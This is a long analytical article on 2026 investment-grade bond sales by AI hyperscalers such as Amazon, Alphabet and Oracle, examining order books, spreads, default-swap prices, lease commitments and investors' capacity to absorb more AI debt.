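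Surprise is the most obvious explanation for the difference in orders. Amazon sold its bonds several weeks before its quarterly results, in a week when nobody expected a sale of that size. Alphabet had published its results and new spending forecast two weeks before its sale, so investors had time to prepare for more borrowing. Oracle's sale in February also suggests that warning investors helps. The day before its record bond sale, Oracle announced that it would also raise about $25 billion by selling equity, which reassured investors, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). But the equity also made Oracle a safer borrower, so the warning may not be what reassured them. Amazon, like Alphabet, also gave investors some guidance about future supply, but this didn't seem to help Amazon much.

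Investors may have preferred Alphabet to Amazon, but that alone can't explain the weak demand in July, because Amazon had attracted $126 billion of orders in March. Moody's rates Alphabet Aa2, two grades above Amazon's A1, and S&P rates it AA+, one grade above Amazon. But in late July, five-year credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, cost between 57 and 78 basis points a year for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, so the market didn't treat Alphabet and Amazon as very different risks.

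A better version of this argument is that investors had recently bought a lot of Amazon's debt. Amazon had raised $37 billion in its previous dollar bond sale, four months earlier, while Alphabet had raised $20 billion in its own, six months earlier. A fund manager who liked both companies equally could have had more room in the portfolio for Alphabet's bonds.

The market also changed between the two dates. In Amazon's week, high-grade sales had an average cover ratio of 3.17, down from 4.02 in the first half of the year, so investors were more cautious about all issuers. If Informa Connect's averages use peak order books, weaker demand across the market explains a little over half the gap between Amazon's 2.5 and the first-half average. This estimate is slightly too high because that week's average includes Amazon's own sale. By early August, Treasury prices had risen and investors were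 more positive. Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K, described "a few days now of positive reactions from investors", especially to technology bonds.

But a few good days seem too little to explain such a large change. The Texas data centre bonds had struggled only a week before. In March, Amazon had attracted one of the largest order books on record the day after war closed the market for new bonds. Companies also choose when to sell, and Alphabet may have waited for the mood to improve. If so, some of its success came from timing, which other companies could copy.

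The last explanation is that Alphabet attracted more orders because it opened with a higher spread. Its price talk on the 40-year bond was 10 basis points above Amazon's. Hotchkiss and colleagues found that orders change by an average of 0.8% per basis point, which suggests that the higher spread would add about 8% to the book. The stronger response in Amazon's own July sale suggests about 15%. Alphabet's peak book was 85% larger than Amazon's, so the opening spread explains only a small part of the difference. These estimates are rough because they assume that investors respond to a higher opening spread as they do to a cut during the sale.

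Amazon and Alphabet opened with nearly the same premium over their existing bonds. Amazon's final premium was 13 to 19 basis points after its banks cut the opening offer by 20 to 25, so it started at roughly 33 to 44. Alphabet's opening premium was as much as 40.

Two sales can't show which of the other explanations matters most, because they all changed together. The sales came from different companies, and Alphabet's had more warning, a better market and a longer gap before it. Surprise could account for almost all of the extra $53 billion of orders or almost none. To separate the causes, investors would need sales that differed in only one respect, such as another unexpected Amazon sale in a strong market. The opening spread seems to have played only a small role. Surprise probably mattered more, because other hyperscalers' bonds fell on the day of Amazon's sale, which is consistent with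 investors suddenly raising their estimates of future supply.

### Apollo's chart of falling cover ratios

Three weeks before Alphabet's sale, Slok at Apollo published a chart that seemed to show demand for hyperscaler bonds collapsing. *Cover ratios for hyperscaler bonds declining* (2026) puts the ratio at nearly 5 in February and below 2 in July. The ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell only about half a point over the same period, Ma reported, so most of the decline was specific to the hyperscalers.

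Apollo divides "reported investor orders" by the amount issued, without specifying whether it uses peak or final orders. If the July figure refers to Amazon's sale, it must use final orders, because peak orders were 2.5 times the amount sold. The February figure could use either. Peak orders for the Oracle and Alphabet sales were a little over five times the amount sold, and final orders were probably somewhat lower, so "nearly 5" is plausible for final orders. If Apollo used peak orders for February, the chart exaggerates the fall. Using peak orders throughout, the ratio still fell by about half, from just over 5 to 2.5.

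A larger problem is that the July figure, the last in the series, appears to rest on Amazon's sale alone, which was unexpected and came in a weak week. Even on peak orders, the decline before July was uneven, because Meta's ratio in April was higher than Amazon's in March. One more sale could change the apparent trend, as Alphabet's did in August with a peak ratio of 4.6.

Alphabet's final order book would make a better comparison with Apollo's July figure, but press accounts give only the peak. If Alphabet had lost the same 34% of orders as Amazon, it would have finished with about $76 billion and a ratio of 3.0. It would have had to lose about 64% to fall to Amazon's 1.6. That is very unlikely for a sale whose spread on the longest bond fell by 25 basis points, so demand almost certainly recovered on either measure.

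Alphabet's sale is strong evidence against reading the chart as a steady decline that would soon leave hyperscalers without buyers. Slok concluded only that investors might need wider spreads, and Alphabet's 40-year bond did carry a wider spread than in February. The sale fits that conclusion, but it can't prove that the wider spread brought the investors back.

### Record supply and cancelled orders

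Alphabet sold its bonds during an unusually busy August. US companies sold $80 billion of investment-grade bonds that week, the most in any August week on record, and $56 billion the week after, according to the credit news service 9fin. By 17 August the month's total had reached $145.2 billion, beating the August record of $136 billion set in 2020, according to 第一财经's *美国投资级债券8月发行创历年同月新高* (2026). 金融界 put the August average since 2019 at about $95 billion. Sales in June and July had also set records for those months.

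第一财经 reports that investors withdrew a sharply higher share of their initial orders in the week of 10 August, though it gives no figures. It attributes the rise to the volume of new bonds, which had made buyers more selective about what they bought and at what price.

Most of that week's borrowers had little to do with AI, so we can't conclude from the withdrawals that investors were tired of AI bonds in particular. 9fin names the machinery maker Caterpillar and the food company Tyson Foods among the borrowers, and says that investors welcomed the break from AI. Heavy AI borrowing may still have made investors fussier about everyone's bonds.

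More withdrawals can also mean that banks are pushing harder for low yields on behalf of issuers. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Record supply meets disciplined buyers* describes a euro bond sale by the grid operator TenneT Germany. The banks opened one tranche at a yield of 4.875% and cut it to 4.375%, below the 4.5% to 4.6% that the fund manager thought fair even after a modest concession. Investors withdrew more than 60% of the orders for that tranche, compared with an average of 22% for the year. They had wanted the bonds at a fair price, and the sale still ended with orders for more than twice the amount on offer.

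It is hard to say whether investors wanted fewer bonds or the banks pushed them harder on price without knowing how far US banks cut spreads that week. The record supply did not make borrowing much more expensive for high-grade companies in general. Their average spread was still below 80 basis points in the first days of September, according to a Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives (2026), and companies were hurrying to sell more bonds while spreads were still low.

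## Why do investors want extra yield on AI debt?

Reschke put the extra yield on hyperscaler bonds at about 55 basis points over other US companies' debt. Earlier in August, Karen Choi, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, estimated that technology bonds had a spread of 89 basis points, only nine more than the investment-grade market, CTV News reported. The two figures probably compare different bonds, so both can be right.

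### What the 55 basis points could mean

By Choi's numbers, the average investment-grade spread is 80 basis points. Adding 55 to that puts the average for hyperscalers at 130 or more, which is higher than most other published figures. Dow Jones' *The AI Bond Bonanza Could be a Big Problem* (2026) gives an average of 105 for hyperscaler bonds maturing in 2035. Murugaboopathy found a median spread of 118 at issue for bonds with maturities of more than 20 years that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold in 2026.

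The technology sector also includes many non-hyperscalers, but this explains only part of the gap. Technology made up about 10% of the Bloomberg US Corporate Index in June, according to Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026), and hyperscalers make up nearly 5% of the dollar market, or about half the sector. If hyperscalers average 132 and the whole sector averages 89, the other technology companies must average around 50, or 30 below the market. That seems too low for a group with many middling credit ratings. The result would be less extreme if the index counted Amazon as a retailer.

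Oracle probably explains more of the extra yield. The Next Web reported that Oracle had about $117 billion of debt in Bloomberg's high-grade index in June. That is roughly a third of the $360 billion of hyperscaler dollar debt that Sage Advisory estimated. By August, Oracle's bonds were close to junk levels. If their spread were 200 basis points and the other four companies' were 100, the weighted average would be about 132, close to what Reschke's figure implies, but the other four would pay only 20 basis points more than the market.

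Longer bonds also usually carry wider spreads. In Murugaboopathy's data, the median spread was 40 basis points for bonds of two to four years, 60 for five to seven years and 118 for the longest. A borrower with unusually many long bonds therefore has a high average spread, even if each bond pays no more than a comparable one from another company.

Reschke may also have compared hyperscalers only with companies with similar ratings, which pay less than the market average. Subtracting 55 from the Dow Jones figure of 105 leaves 50, a plausible spread for highly rated borrowers. If so, the premium would be large even without Oracle.

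Anyone with access to bond data could check Oracle's share, the maturities and the ratings if they knew which index the 55 figure came from, but ПРАЙМ doesn't name it. Because Oracle may make up a large share of that index, the figure is a poor guide to what any one company pays.

### How the discount became a premium

Technology companies used to borrow more cheaply than other companies. *Mega-issuance and the AI arms race* (Ware, Donahue and Talaga, 2025) found that in mid-September 2025, ten-year technology bonds rated BBB had spreads 12 basis points below those of other non-financial companies. Seven weeks later, after large bond sales by Oracle, Meta and Alphabet, that advantage had disappeared. By 17 July 2026, the technology sector's average spread was 83 basis points, compared with 76 for the market, according to the Japanese bank MUFG (2026).

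The change is larger for the hyperscalers alone. Dow Jones reported that their 2035 bonds had an average spread of 44 basis points in August 2025, so the spread rose by 61 basis points in a year, to 105. The market's average spread rose from about 74 basis points in September 2025, according to Ware and colleagues, to 80, according to Choi. Hyperscalers went from paying roughly 30 basis points less than the average company to paying 25 more.

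The average yield on the 2035 bonds rose 95 basis points, from 4.75% to 5.7%. The wider spread over Treasuries accounts for nearly two-thirds of that increase, and higher Treasury yields account for the rest.

### Too many bonds, and more to come

The simplest explanation is that investors need a better price to buy so many bonds. 金融界 reported that JPMorgan's strategists linked a widening of about 15 basis points in some hyperscalers' spreads to $75 billion of extra bonds in June and July. The $75 billion matches the combined size of the Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon sales. If JPMorgan meant those three, two-thirds of the new debt came from companies outside the five hyperscalers. Alphabet's bonds don't become riskier merely because Nvidia borrows, so the wider spreads are fairly good evidence that supply matters.

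Neil Sutherland, head of US fixed income at Schroders, told Reuters that investors want a larger premium from Amazon and Google as the companies issue more bonds, though "it's not really a credit issue" for them.

Investors also lose money if later bond sales widen spreads further. A bond maturing in 2035 loses about 7% of its price for each percentage point that its yield rises. If its spread over Treasuries is 105 basis points, a widening of 15 basis points offsets a year of that extra income. Some hyperscaler bonds lost about that much in two months. Investors who expect many more bond sales therefore have good reason to demand more yield now, even if they are sure the company will repay.

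Goldman Sachs expects the five hyperscalers to sell about $250 billion of bonds in 2026 and $400 billion in 2027, Murugaboopathy reported. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026) attributes some of the widening to buyers who want protection in case the companies soon sell more bonds. It found that the concession on long bonds rose from 5 basis points for Nvidia in June to more than 20 for Amazon in July and Alphabet in August. BNY's figure for Alphabet is higher than the 10 to 15 basis points other analysts gave for the whole sale.

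### Default risk and credit default swaps

Investors may also think repayment has become less certain. Jackson and Liu say spreads have closely tracked hyperscalers' free cash flow, which fell by around 24% in 2025, according to Neuberger Berman. But higher capital expenditure both reduces free cash flow and leads to more bond sales, so the link fits the supply explanation just as well.

Most of the companies remain very safe by the usual measures. Morgan Stanley put their average net debt at 0.5 times annual earnings (EBITDA), compared with 1.8 times for US non-financial companies. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported these figures in *天量资本开支的“来源”* (2026) and added that the group held more cash than reported debt.

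Credit default swaps give a more direct price for default risk. The table shows the yearly cost of five years' cover, in basis points of the amount insured.

| Borrower | August 2025 | 17 July 2026 | 19 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 43 | 189 | 213 |
| Alphabet | 33 | – | 56 |
| The four hyperscalers other than Oracle | – | 48 to 76 | – |
| Investment-grade index | – | 51 | – |

In August, insuring $10 million of Alphabet's debt against default cost $56,000 a year, compared with $213,000 for Oracle's. If lenders recover 40% of their money in a default, a common assumption, these prices imply that the chance of default within five years is about 5% for Alphabet and 16% for Oracle.

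The figure for Alphabet is hard to take literally. Less than 1% of the investment-grade market has defaulted in 26 years, according to Dow Jones, and Alphabet is one of the highest-rated companies in that market. The price of a swap includes a reward for bearing risk, and it rises when many people want protection at once. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains that banks buy swaps to keep their exposure to each borrower within limits. A bank that arranges more loans for a company may need more swaps on it, so heavy borrowing can raise the price of protection even if the company's prospects haven't changed. The paper also found that the cost of protection had risen more than bond spreads for most hyperscalers.

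MUFG describes Oracle's swaps as a proxy that investors use to hedge against trouble in AI credit generally, so some of the 213 basis points reflects worries about other companies.

Oracle's default risk has probably increased. In its 2026 financial year, it generated $32.0 billion of operating cash and spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure, according to *Oracle, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. In June, Oracle (2026) said it didn't expect to sell more debt in the calendar year, so its own near-term supply is a weak explanation for why its spread is the widest in the group.

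### Long bonds and a concentrated bet

Investors who lend for 30 years have to consider whether an AI data centre will still be useful long after its first chips have worn out. The supply of long-term AI bonds is also large relative to the number of natural buyers. Jackson and Liu say that European pension funds want long bonds to match the pensions they will owe, but US demand for long corporate debt is narrower. They think this is why hyperscalers' spreads rise more steeply with maturity.

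Murugaboopathy's medians don't show the same steepening. From 2025 to 2026, the median spread rose by 10 basis points on short and medium-term bonds and by 9.5 on the longest. But the data stop in early July and give no extra weight to the most recent sales, so they would miss most of a change that came in the summer. BNY's figures on concessions suggest that the change came then.

Investors also want more yield because of concentration risk. Between January and mid-June, hyperscalers' weight in a global corporate bond index rose from about 1.9% to 2.8%, according to Vontobel's *Credit at a crossroads* (2026). A fund that holds bonds from five hyperscalers could still lose money on all of them if AI earns less than expected.

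These bonds may also offer less protection against a fall in share prices than they used to. Manish Kabra, a strategist at Société Générale, compared changes in hyperscalers' default swap prices with changes in their share valuations. He told Dow Jones that the correlation was −0.29 over about five years and has been −0.49 since October 2025. Negative correlations mean that valuations tended to fall when the cost of default protection rose. The recent period is short, so the change may not last.

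### What headline debt leaves out

In *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, Leung (2026) added up the obligations in the five hyperscalers' filings and found $430 billion of borrowings, nearly twice as much in signed leases that hadn't begun, and a similar amount in purchase commitments. In September, All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) reported a later, much higher count by Moody's.

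| Five hyperscalers | Leung, July 2026 | Moody's, September 2026 | When it becomes a balance-sheet liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowings | $430 billion | – | At once |
| Leases not yet begun | $821 billion | Over $1 trillion | When the company gets use of the building |
| Purchase commitments | $829 billion | $1.57 trillion | Usually when the supplier delivers |
| Guarantees | – | $137 billion | Depends on the type of guarantee |

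Of these commitments, leases are the most like ordinary debt. A hyperscaler may sign a lease years before a data centre is ready, and US accounting rules keep the future rent off the balance sheet until the lease begins. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), Moody's counted $662 billion of leases in February that had been signed but had not begun. That was 113% of the companies' adjusted debt, a Moody's measure that includes leases already under way.

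Adding the whole $662 billion would more than double adjusted debt, but would overstate the increase because much of the rent is due many years from now. When a lease begins, accountants record the present value of the payments. If, for illustration, the rent were paid in 15 equal annual payments and discounted at 5%, each $100 would become a liability of about $69, and the leases would add roughly $458 billion, or 78%, to adjusted debt. Moody's expects higher earnings to offset some of the strain.

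The leases have grown quickly since then. Microsoft's rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year, 9fin reported, and the company added $132.5 billion of leases in the last quarter alone, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high*. But not all of this is certain to become debt. The leases start between the 2027 and 2033 financial years, and some are conditional, according to BTW Media's account of Microsoft's annual filing.

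Guarantees are harder to measure. Meta rents its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana from a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Moody's, quoting Meta's filings, reports an initial commitment of $12.3 billion for four years, with options to extend to 20. Lenders wouldn't normally finance such a specialised building on a four-year lease, so Meta also guaranteed the data centre's value. If Meta leaves and the data centre is worth less than an agreed threshold, Meta pays the difference. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. For example, if Meta left when the threshold was $24 billion and the data centre was worth $14 billion, Meta would owe $10 billion.

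Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee at the end of 2025. Under US rules, a company counts rent for a lease extension as a liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. The company records a liability for this kind of guarantee only if a payout is probable. A company that thinks it will probably renew, but isn't reasonably certain, can therefore leave out both the later rent and the guarantee, although it will quite likely have to pay one or the other. Moody's says it may add its own estimate to such a company's debt.

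The joint venture, Beignet, sold $27 billion of bonds to build the campus. Meta owns only 20% of it and doesn't report the bonds as its own debt. Ware and colleagues found that Meta had about $29 billion of corporate debt at the start of October 2025, so including Beignet's bonds would nearly have doubled it. By August 2026 the bonds yielded about 6.95%, up from a low of 5.65% the previous autumn, though rising Treasury yields caused part of the increase.

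Companies sell much of this data-centre debt only to large institutions, as 144A-for-life bonds, which are never publicly registered. Jackson and Liu point out that Bloomberg's main US corporate index excludes these bonds. A premium calculated from the index may therefore miss both the extra debt and the higher yields investors get for holding it.

Rating agencies disagree about when to count the leases. According to 华尔街见闻, S&P includes leases that haven't started if they resemble debt, while Moody's and Fitch leave them out of their main measures. Leung argues that calling all the commitments debt is misleading, because suppliers still owe the chips they haven't delivered. David Gonzales of Moody's told Fortune (2026) that the companies hadn't avoided the lease liabilities, which were merely "yet to be on the balance sheet."

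The companies disclose their leases and purchase commitments in their filings, and investors still bought Amazon's record bond sale only weeks after Moody's February report. The obligations are a sound reason for investors to ask for more yield, but we can't tell how much of the current spread they explain.

### Telling supply from credit risk

PIMCO's comparison of dollar and euro bonds comes closest to isolating the effect of supply. Karoui (2026), in *The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade*, tracked Amazon and Alphabet bonds in both currencies from March to August, matched them for sensitivity to yields, and found that the dollar bonds did worse. Net new supply in 2026 had reached nearly $120 billion in the dollar index and about €22 billion in the euro index. The gap between the two sets of bonds had narrowed slightly by 10 August, according to a version of the article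 in Advisor Perspectives, but remained near its widest in months.

This is good evidence that supply widened dollar spreads. But the method measures only the difference between the currencies, and any rise in default risk would affect both. Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) found in *Big tech, big debt* that spreads on hyperscalers' euro bonds also rose at every maturity, while other companies' spreads stayed stable. The increases followed news of both higher capital expenditure and more bond sales, so it's unclear which one worried investors.

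Differences between companies are better evidence of credit risk. SpaceX and Amazon each sold $25 billion of bonds within about two weeks, in much the same market. GlobalCapital found that SpaceX's bonds soon fell sharply, while Amazon's spreads barely moved at first. If buyers had cared only about the volume of AI debt, the two should have moved more alike. SpaceX's lower ratings and negative free cash flow probably explain much of the difference.

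The supply of new bonds therefore looks like the main cause of the extra yield for Alphabet and Amazon, and probably for Meta, while credit risk matters much more for Oracle and SpaceX. Any percentage split between the two causes would be a guess. Microsoft could help separate them, because it hasn't sold a bond since 2017 but has taken on very large leases. If its spreads rose as much as Alphabet's, its own bond sales couldn't explain the rise, although investors' fear of future sales still might.

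### Bargain or warning?

The case for buying is that investors get more yield from companies that are still very likely to repay. Mohit Mittal of PIMCO argued in August that hyperscaler shares need many things to go right to return more than 7% a year over a decade, while bondholders would do badly only if many things went wrong. His comparison assumes a bond that yields 7%, which is about what Beignet's bonds paid, but the average hyperscaler bond due in 2035 yielded 5.7%.

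The argument still holds at the lower yield for a buyer who can keep the bond to maturity. With a spread of 105 basis points and a 60% loss in a default, the buyer should do better than with Treasuries unless the chance of default by 2035 is above roughly 15%. That leaves a wide margin for Alphabet or Amazon and a narrower one for Oracle, although Oracle's bonds also yield more than the average.

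Cambridge Associates, an investment adviser, argued the opposite earlier in the year. *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026) argues that spreads were too low to compensate investors for complicated deal structures and the risk that chips and buildings become obsolete before companies repay the debt. It compares the buildout with the fibre-optic networks of the early 2000s, which eventually proved useful but left some of their builders in financial distress.

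Hyperscalers' spreads have widened since then, which answers part of the objection. But the 55-basis-point premium is over a market where spreads are low by past standards. Adding it to Choi's 80 gives 135, still less than the 171 that the average investment-grade company paid in October 2022. A fund that has to report its results every quarter also may not be able to wait until 2035, and it would lose a year's extra income if spreads widened by another 15 basis points.

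## How much more AI debt can investors hold?

In early August, JPMorgan estimated that hyperscalers could sell about $1.7 trillion more high-grade debt, nearly eight times what they had sold so far in 2026. According to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*, they could issue this much before investors might worry about holding too much debt from the same few companies. The summary does not include the level of concentration that would cause worry or the spread investors would want. The spread matters because investors who would hold that much debt at 150 basis points might refuse at 100.

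### What companies can owe and what funds will hold

Other estimates of capacity are based on the borrowers' finances. Amanda Lynam, who leads credit strategy research at Goldman Sachs, calculated that about $2 trillion of debt would bring the hyperscalers to two times annual earnings (EBITDA) after subtracting their cash, or three times before subtracting it. She considers both levels reasonable for an investment-grade company. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, said on 1 September that six hyperscalers could fairly easily add about $1.5 trillion because they have less debt relative to earnings than the rest of the market, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026).

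Companies' capacity to borrow, measured against their earnings, can grow even while they take on debt. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, reports that hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their EBITDA by $323 billion. At three times EBITDA, the extra earnings would support $969 billion of new debt, so the companies used well under half of their added capacity.

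Lynam thinks the amount of debt the US investment-grade market can reasonably absorb is a tighter constraint than the companies' ability to repay. The market's three largest borrowers are US banks, none of which has more than $175 billion of debt in Bloomberg's index or makes up more than 2.3% of it. If the hyperscalers' debts grew to the same size, they could add $510 billion, about a quarter of what their finances would allow. Five companies with $175 billion each would owe $875 billion, so Lynam's figure implies that they already owed about $365 billion, close to Sage Advisory's estimate of their dollar debt.

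| Estimate | Additional debt | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, by leverage | About $2 trillion | Debt relative to earnings |
| JPMorgan researchers | About $1.7 trillion | Investors' worries about concentration |
| JPMorgan Asset Management | About $1.5 trillion | Debt relative to earnings |
| Goldman Sachs, by index size | $510 billion | The size of the largest US banks, in the dollar market only |

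Some of Lynam's clients thought even $510 billion was too high. They own far more technology shares than bank shares, so they have less appetite for technology debt. The room for more debt also differs by company. Oracle has $117 billion of debt in the index, only $58 billion less than the largest bank, and a fund's unused room for Microsoft bonds doesn't let it buy more of Oracle's.

The $1.7 trillion looks too high if the companies have to sell all that debt now. If $175 billion is 2.3% of the index, the whole index is worth about $7.6 trillion. Adding $1.7 trillion to the hyperscalers' $365 billion would raise their share from about 5% to 22%. That is close to the 21% that Neuberger Berman gives for the entire banking sector, and JPMorgan may have used banks as its benchmark, though this is a guess. But that 21% is spread across many banks, while the five hyperscalers would average more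 than 4% each, nearly twice the largest bank's share.

The estimate is easier to believe as a total for several years. If the rest of the index grew by 5% a year for five years, the hyperscalers' share would be 18%. If the companies also sold 40% of the new debt outside the US, their share would be about 13%, an average of 2.6% per company. That is not far above Lynam's limit, which is equivalent to 11.5% for five companies, or above the nearly 10% share that Jackson and Liu expect by 2030.

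### How fast will companies use the room?

The 40% comes from JPMorgan's midyear forecast. Estrada (2026) reports in *What bubble?* that in June the bank expected hyperscalers to sell $150 billion of bonds in the US in 2026 and the equivalent of $100 billion abroad. 金融界 reported that by 7 August, Spear's team of strategists at the bank expected $317 billion. JPMorgan Asset Management's forecast, published two days earlier, was lower.

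| Forecast of hyperscaler bond sales | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, June | $250 billion | – |
| Goldman Sachs, summer | $250 billion | $400 billion |
| JPMorgan Asset Management, 5 August | $279 billion | $220 billion to $300 billion |
| JPMorgan strategists, 7 August | $317 billion | – |

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that S&P Global's figure for 2026 was $400 billion, which looks much higher but includes "related entities" such as Nvidia. BNP Paribas had counted $220 billion by 10 August. That left $59 billion to $97 billion for the rest of the year under the two August forecasts, or between two and four more sales the size of Amazon's in July.

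The forecasts for 2027 differ mainly over how much of their spending companies will borrow. Goldman Sachs expects them to borrow $400 billion, or 35% of capital expenditure, which implies spending of about $1.14 trillion. JPMorgan's June outlook forecasts similar spending, more than $1.1 trillion, and operating cash flow of more than $900 billion. Spending would therefore exceed cash flow by roughly $200 billion, which Jackson and Liu's range would cover with a little left over. Borrowing $400 billion would leave the companies with much more for dividends, share buybacks or cash reserves.

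If companies sold $300 billion of bonds a year, the $1.7 trillion of room would last nearly six years. The $510 billion of room in the dollar market would last a little under three years if they sold 60% of those bonds in the US, or just over two at the pace Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2027. Both could easily run out earlier, because JPMorgan's forecast for 2026 rose by $67 billion in less than two months.

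In November 2025, JPMorgan's strategists expected the whole data centre buildout to need about $1.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds over five years. They also expected about $150 billion from leveraged finance (lending to riskier companies) and up to $40 billion a year from securities backed by data centres. That left $1.4 trillion for private credit and governments to help cover, according to InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025).

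By June 2026, the investment-grade figure had risen to more than $2.1 trillion. JPMorgan had raised its estimate of the total cost from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, and it expected developers to borrow more of each project's cost, more than 85% on average. Jackson and Liu's figure is similar, at about $2 trillion through 2030.

This $2 trillion forecast includes borrowing for data centre developers and chips, while the $1.7 trillion capacity estimate covers only hyperscalers, so the $300 billion difference doesn't measure a shortfall in investor demand. Brill also expects hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. If he is right, their need to borrow could start falling in 2028, before most of the capacity estimates end.

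### What happens when a fund is full?

Many pension funds and insurers limit their holdings of any one borrower's debt to roughly 2% or 3% of their assets, Karen Choi of Capital Group told CTV News. A fund with $50 billion in assets and a 2% limit can hold $1 billion of Amazon's debt. If it already holds $800 million, it can buy only $200 million more, even if Amazon doubles the spread it offers.

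Suppose ten such funds are the only buyers for a new $5 billion bond. Each wants $100 million of it for every 10 basis points of spread above 100. Funds near their limit already hold $800 million of the company's debt, and the others hold none. The table shows their total orders.

| Spread (basis points) | No funds near their limit | Five funds near their limit | All ten near their limit |
|---|---|---|---|
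| 110 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 120 | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 130 | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | $2 billion |
| 150 | $5 billion | $3.5 billion | $2 billion |
| 180 | $8 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |

With no funds near their limit, the company sells its $5 billion of bonds at a spread of 150 basis points. With five near their limit, it has to pay 180, an extra $15 million a year, because only the other five will buy more at a higher spread. With all ten near their limit, the company can't sell the full amount at any spread. Issuer limits therefore make borrowing more expensive well before they make it impossible, and to outsiders the early stage looks the same as investors simply asking for a better price.

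A fund can hold more of a borrower's debt as the fund grows. If the $50 billion portfolio grows by 5%, its limit for each borrower rises by $50 million. Across the market, this growth helps only a little. If the $7.6 trillion index grew by 5% a year and each of the five hyperscalers could be 2.3% of it, investors could hold about $44 billion more of their debt each year, against planned sales of $200 billion or more. Repayments also let investors buy more, but only slowly, because so many of the new bonds last for 30 or 40 years.

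New buyers could take on more AI debt. Lynam counts $4.5 trillion of uninvested money in private credit, infrastructure, property and private equity funds, though they could also spend it on other investments. Funds that track an index also have to buy more of a company's bonds as its weight in the index rises, whatever the spread. Lynam says some junk bond indices cap each borrower at 2% or 3%, but the main investment-grade indices don't.

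### Have funds reached their limits?

JPMorgan's researchers said in August that insurers had not hit their limits. Reschke's colleague John Servidea was slightly more cautious, telling J.P. Morgan (2026) that concentration limits weren't yet "a huge concern" but were "part of the dialogue".

Zach Ablon, who runs Goldman Sachs' credit sales desk, saw insurers pull back. In large AI bond sales in the first quarter of 2026, about 15 insurers would each order $50 million or more of the 30-year bonds. By the end of the second quarter, about half as many did. Ablon thought the causes could include concentration limits, the bonds' poor performance and the companies' rising capital expenditure.

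Only the first of those causes would make a higher spread useless. In the example above, funds at their limit order the same amount at 150 basis points as at 120, so cutting the spread loses none of their orders. Amazon's July sale lost 34% of its orders when its banks cut the spread by 20 to 25 basis points, which suggests that most of the investors placing orders still had room. However, padding may account for part of that fall, and funds that were already full wouldn't have ordered at all.

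Some investors have room for more AI debt but are waiting. Brill, who invests in these bonds for the fund manager Invesco, says his team is holding back cash because it expects the bonds to get cheaper. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, says in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* that even if the bonds are a good deal now, they will be a better one later. These investors should return once the spread is high enough, so their absence is weak evidence of how much debt the market can hold.

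### Who wants a 40-year bond?

Pension funds and life insurers buy long bonds because they owe money far in the future. A promise to pay $100 in 30 years costs $23 to fund today if yields are 5%, but $31 if they fall to 4%, a rise of a third. An ordinary 30-year bond would gain about 17% from the same fall, and a three-year bond about 3%. A fund that holds short bonds to cover long promises can therefore develop a large shortfall when yields fall, even if every borrower repays.

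Jackson and Liu noted that this demand is narrower in the US than in Europe. One likely reason is that many American workers save for retirement in individual accounts, which don't promise a fixed pension and so create no long-term debt to match with bonds.

In November 2025, UBS's *AI growth intact despite rising debt funding* cited the scarcity of new long-term corporate bonds as a reason to expect strong demand for them from insurers and pension funds. In March 2026, Anders Persson, a global head of fixed income, told Fortune (2026) that investors' willingness to buy 30- and 40-year bonds showed they were "very comfortable" with the balance of risk and reward. By early August, companies funding AI had sold 40% of the year's investment-grade bonds with maturities of 15 years or more, and Ablon was finding buyers more comfortable with maturities of ten years or less.

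Long bonds also use up more of the risk a fund is willing to take. If spreads rise by one percentage point, $1 billion of 30-year bonds loses roughly $140 million, compared with about $43 million for five-year bonds. Investors call this sensitivity "spread duration". A fund that limits its risk by this measure can hold only about a third as many 30-year bonds as five-year bonds.

Ablon says Amazon ranks first in the investment-grade index when bonds are weighted by duration, up from 20th a year earlier. Alphabet rose from 86th to 18th. CIBC Private Wealth warns that when a few borrowers have so much weight by spread duration, trouble at those companies can hurt the whole bond market. Lynam's clients pointed out that her $510 billion estimate treats a dollar of 40-year debt like a dollar of three-year debt. If hyperscalers keep selling long bonds, the dollar market may have less room than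 she estimates.

### Selling in other currencies

By early August, hyperscalers had sold bonds in euros, sterling, yen, and Canadian and Australian dollars. Janus Henderson considers this variety helpful because it brings in European investors who want euro and sterling bonds. After further sales in the autumn, Amazon had raised about $36 billion in foreign currencies in 2026 and Alphabet about $35 billion as of late November, according to Brill. Their combined total is close to three-quarters of the $100 billion that JPMorgan had expected from all the hyperscalers.

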